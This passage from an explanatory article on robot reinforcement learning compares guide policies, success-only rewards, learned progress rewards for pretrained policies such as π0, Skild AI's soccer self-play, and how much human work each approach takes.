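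The guide can be a script, a person or a trained policy. It has to do better than random movement, but it does not have to be able to finish the task. In one of Uchendu and Xiao's illustrations, the guide can move an arm to a block but cannot pick the block up. In their tests, the guide had usually learned from recorded data. On one maze, the method worked well with 10,000 recorded steps, a hundredth of the full dataset. On simulated grasping tasks that used camera images, with 2,000 successful demonstrations, it improved faster than the other methods tested and reached the highest success rate.

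### Starting from a policy that sometimes succeeds

If a policy already succeeds now and then, it does not need a separate guide. It can repeat the task, receive 1 for success and 0 for failure, and learn from the difference. How well this works depends heavily on its initial success rate. If a policy succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in a batch of ten trials is:

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

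A program that learns by comparing trials needs successes and failures, so the table also gives the chance of getting both:

| Success rate | Average trials per success | At least one success in 10 | Both success and failure in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 100 | 10% | 10% |
| 20% | 5 | 89% | 89% |
| 50% | 2 | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| 95% | About 1 | Almost 100% | 40% |

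At ten seconds a trial, a policy with a 0.01% success rate needs about 28 hours of practice per success, while one with a 20% success rate needs less than a minute. Feedback becomes scarce again as the success rate nears 100%, because most batches contain no failures. This is less of a problem for programs that store old trials, since they can compare a new success with an earlier failure.

Large pretrained policies have made this starting point common. Companies and laboratories train them to imitate many thousands of recordings of different tasks, after which they can often do a new task, though badly. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder predicts that robot learning will follow the same path as language models, with large-scale imitation followed by reinforcement learning in simulation.

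*Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, by Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine, includes experiments with one of these policies, π0, which has 3.3 billion parameters and takes camera images and written instructions as input. They chose four simulated tasks on which it succeeded 10% to 30% of the time. π0 produces each movement by gradually refining random noise, and their program trained a small extra policy to choose that noise. Because π0 itself did not change, its original skill stayed intact, whatever the early Q-values were. With only a success signal, practice raised the success rate on these tasks to 90%.

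### Adding a learned reward for progress

The same study found that π0 could reach 90% in about half as many steps with a denser reward. A success signal shows that a trial went well, but not which of its actions were responsible. If an arm fumbles for three seconds before it grasps a cup, the fumbling gets as much credit as the grasp until many more trials have shown the difference.

Tsao and colleagues get the denser reward from the robot's own record of successes and failures. They train a network to tell whether a state and action came from a successful trial or a failed one. If f is the network's estimate of the probability that it came from a success, the reward for a step is:

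reward = success + λ·log( f ÷ (1 − f) )

Here success is 1 when the robot completes the task and 0 otherwise. An action with f = 0.9 adds 2.2·λ to the reward, one with f = 0.5 adds nothing, and one with f = 0.1 subtracts 2.2·λ. The program limits the size of this term and retrains the network as new trials come in, without anyone having to decide which events count as progress.

The researchers proved that any policy that maximises this reward also maximises success, if the same action in the same state always has the same result. Real robots do not meet this condition exactly, but the method still worked on a small arm whose policy had been pretrained on a public collection of more than 60,000 recordings. With the learned reward, the arm succeeded more than 80% of the time on all three tasks: putting a toy corn cob in a pot, opening a drawer and covering a knife with a cloth. It failed to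 improve at the first two when it had only the success signal.

The gap was also wide on three simulated kitchen tasks, where the learned reward raised success to about 90% and the success signal alone produced no improvement. A pretrained policy therefore does not guarantee that success-only practice will work. On another set of simulated tasks, the learned reward did better than a reward based on progress estimates from video frames by Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose model.

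The learned reward still depends on having some successes. Tsao and colleagues supplied 200 successful demonstrations when they trained a policy from scratch, because the policy's own success rate started at zero. The reward also needs failures, and learning slowed when they mixed successful trials into the set of failures, which made the reward penalise failed behaviour less.

### A soccer robot with one objective

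Skild AI, which makes general-purpose robot software, used a reward that looks even simpler. According to its *Physical Self-Play* (2026), the company's S1 model learned soccer in simulation by playing against recent versions of itself, with scoring as its only objective. After 140 simulated years, the company transferred the policy to a humanoid robot, which then played a match. The robot could dribble past a defender, shield the ball, tackle, and get up after falling. The company wrote no rewards for these skills during self-play, and says they emerged because they helped the robot score.

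Self-play keeps the reward informative because the opponent improves whenever the robot does. Two equally good players each win about half the time, and that is the rate at which a robot learns the most from winning and losing. But self-play works only once the players can score. Two robots that can barely walk would keep drawing without scoring, and neither would learn anything.

Before S1 began self-play, Skild AI had trained it on videos of people, recordings from sensor gloves, simulation and remotely controlled robots. Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI’s S1 Learns Soccer* (2026) reports, citing the company's published account, that S1 also first practised drills such as kicking and dribbling at different speeds and in different directions. Each drill had its own reward and a reference human movement, which sounds similar to the motion-matching rewards that other humanoids learn from. Takahashi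 (2026), in *Skild AI teaches S1 robot to play soccer*, likewise describes only the self-play stage as free of human demonstrations.

In soccer, therefore, the two approaches taught different skills. People used rewards and examples to teach the robot how to move with a ball, and the robot worked out tactics from goals. The company has not shown how well the robot would play without the drills, so we don't know how much they contributed.

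*RoboNaldo*, a method for training a humanoid to kick a ball at a target, follows the same order. The policy first learns to track a single human kick, which gives it a stable swing, and then trains on rewards for the shot itself. A real Unitree G1 missed its target by 0.73 metres on average from 3 metres away with a still ball, and by 0.86 metres with a moving one. The policy had to learn where to aim and when to strike a moving ball from the later rewards, because a single recorded kick cannot show either.

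### How much human work each route takes

These methods replace some of the work of writing a reward with other kinds of work:

| Route | What people provided | What the robot learns from it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written dense reward | About two days of tuning for a walking robot, by Hwangbo and colleagues' estimate | Whatever the designer can express as a formula | Someone who knows both the task and reinforcement learning |
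| Relabelled goals | A definition of the goal and, at first, one recorded grasp | How to bring about many different outcomes | A goal that the program can read off from any state |
| Demonstrations | 25 to 100 per task, or 10 to 15 minutes for inserting a plug | The order of the steps and a manner of moving | Someone who can already do the task with the robot |
| Jump-start | An existing policy or script | Which states are close to success | A guide that does better than random movement |
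| Pretrained policy | Over 60,000 recordings for the small arm, and a judgement of success in each trial | A rough version of many skills | Some successes at the new task |

Demonstrations are the easiest replacement for a hand-written reward when a person can control the robot. Nair and colleagues point out that someone can record them without knowing anything about robotics or machine learning. But recording them is not always quick. Nair's team threw away more than half of their tower demonstrations because the demonstrator had knocked the tower over while letting go of a block. Legged robots are also much harder to guide by hand than robot arms, which is one reason their designers still write long rewards or borrow recorded motion.

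A pretrained policy takes far more human work than any single reward, but it can be reused for many tasks. If each of the 60,000 recordings took 30 seconds to make, collecting them took 500 hours, about as long as tuning 30 walking rewards at two working days each. A laboratory that downloads the finished policy does none of this work. For each new task, it only has to supply a way of telling success from failure. For the small real arm, a person did this by watching every trial.

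A success signal is the same whether an arm slides a plug gently into a socket or forces it in, but a good reward would distinguish the two. Vecerik and colleagues handled this on their real arm with a separate hand-written controller that adjusted the learning program's commands a thousand times a second. The controller limited the arm's acceleration and made it yield when it pressed against something, so the learning program did not need a penalty for excessive force.
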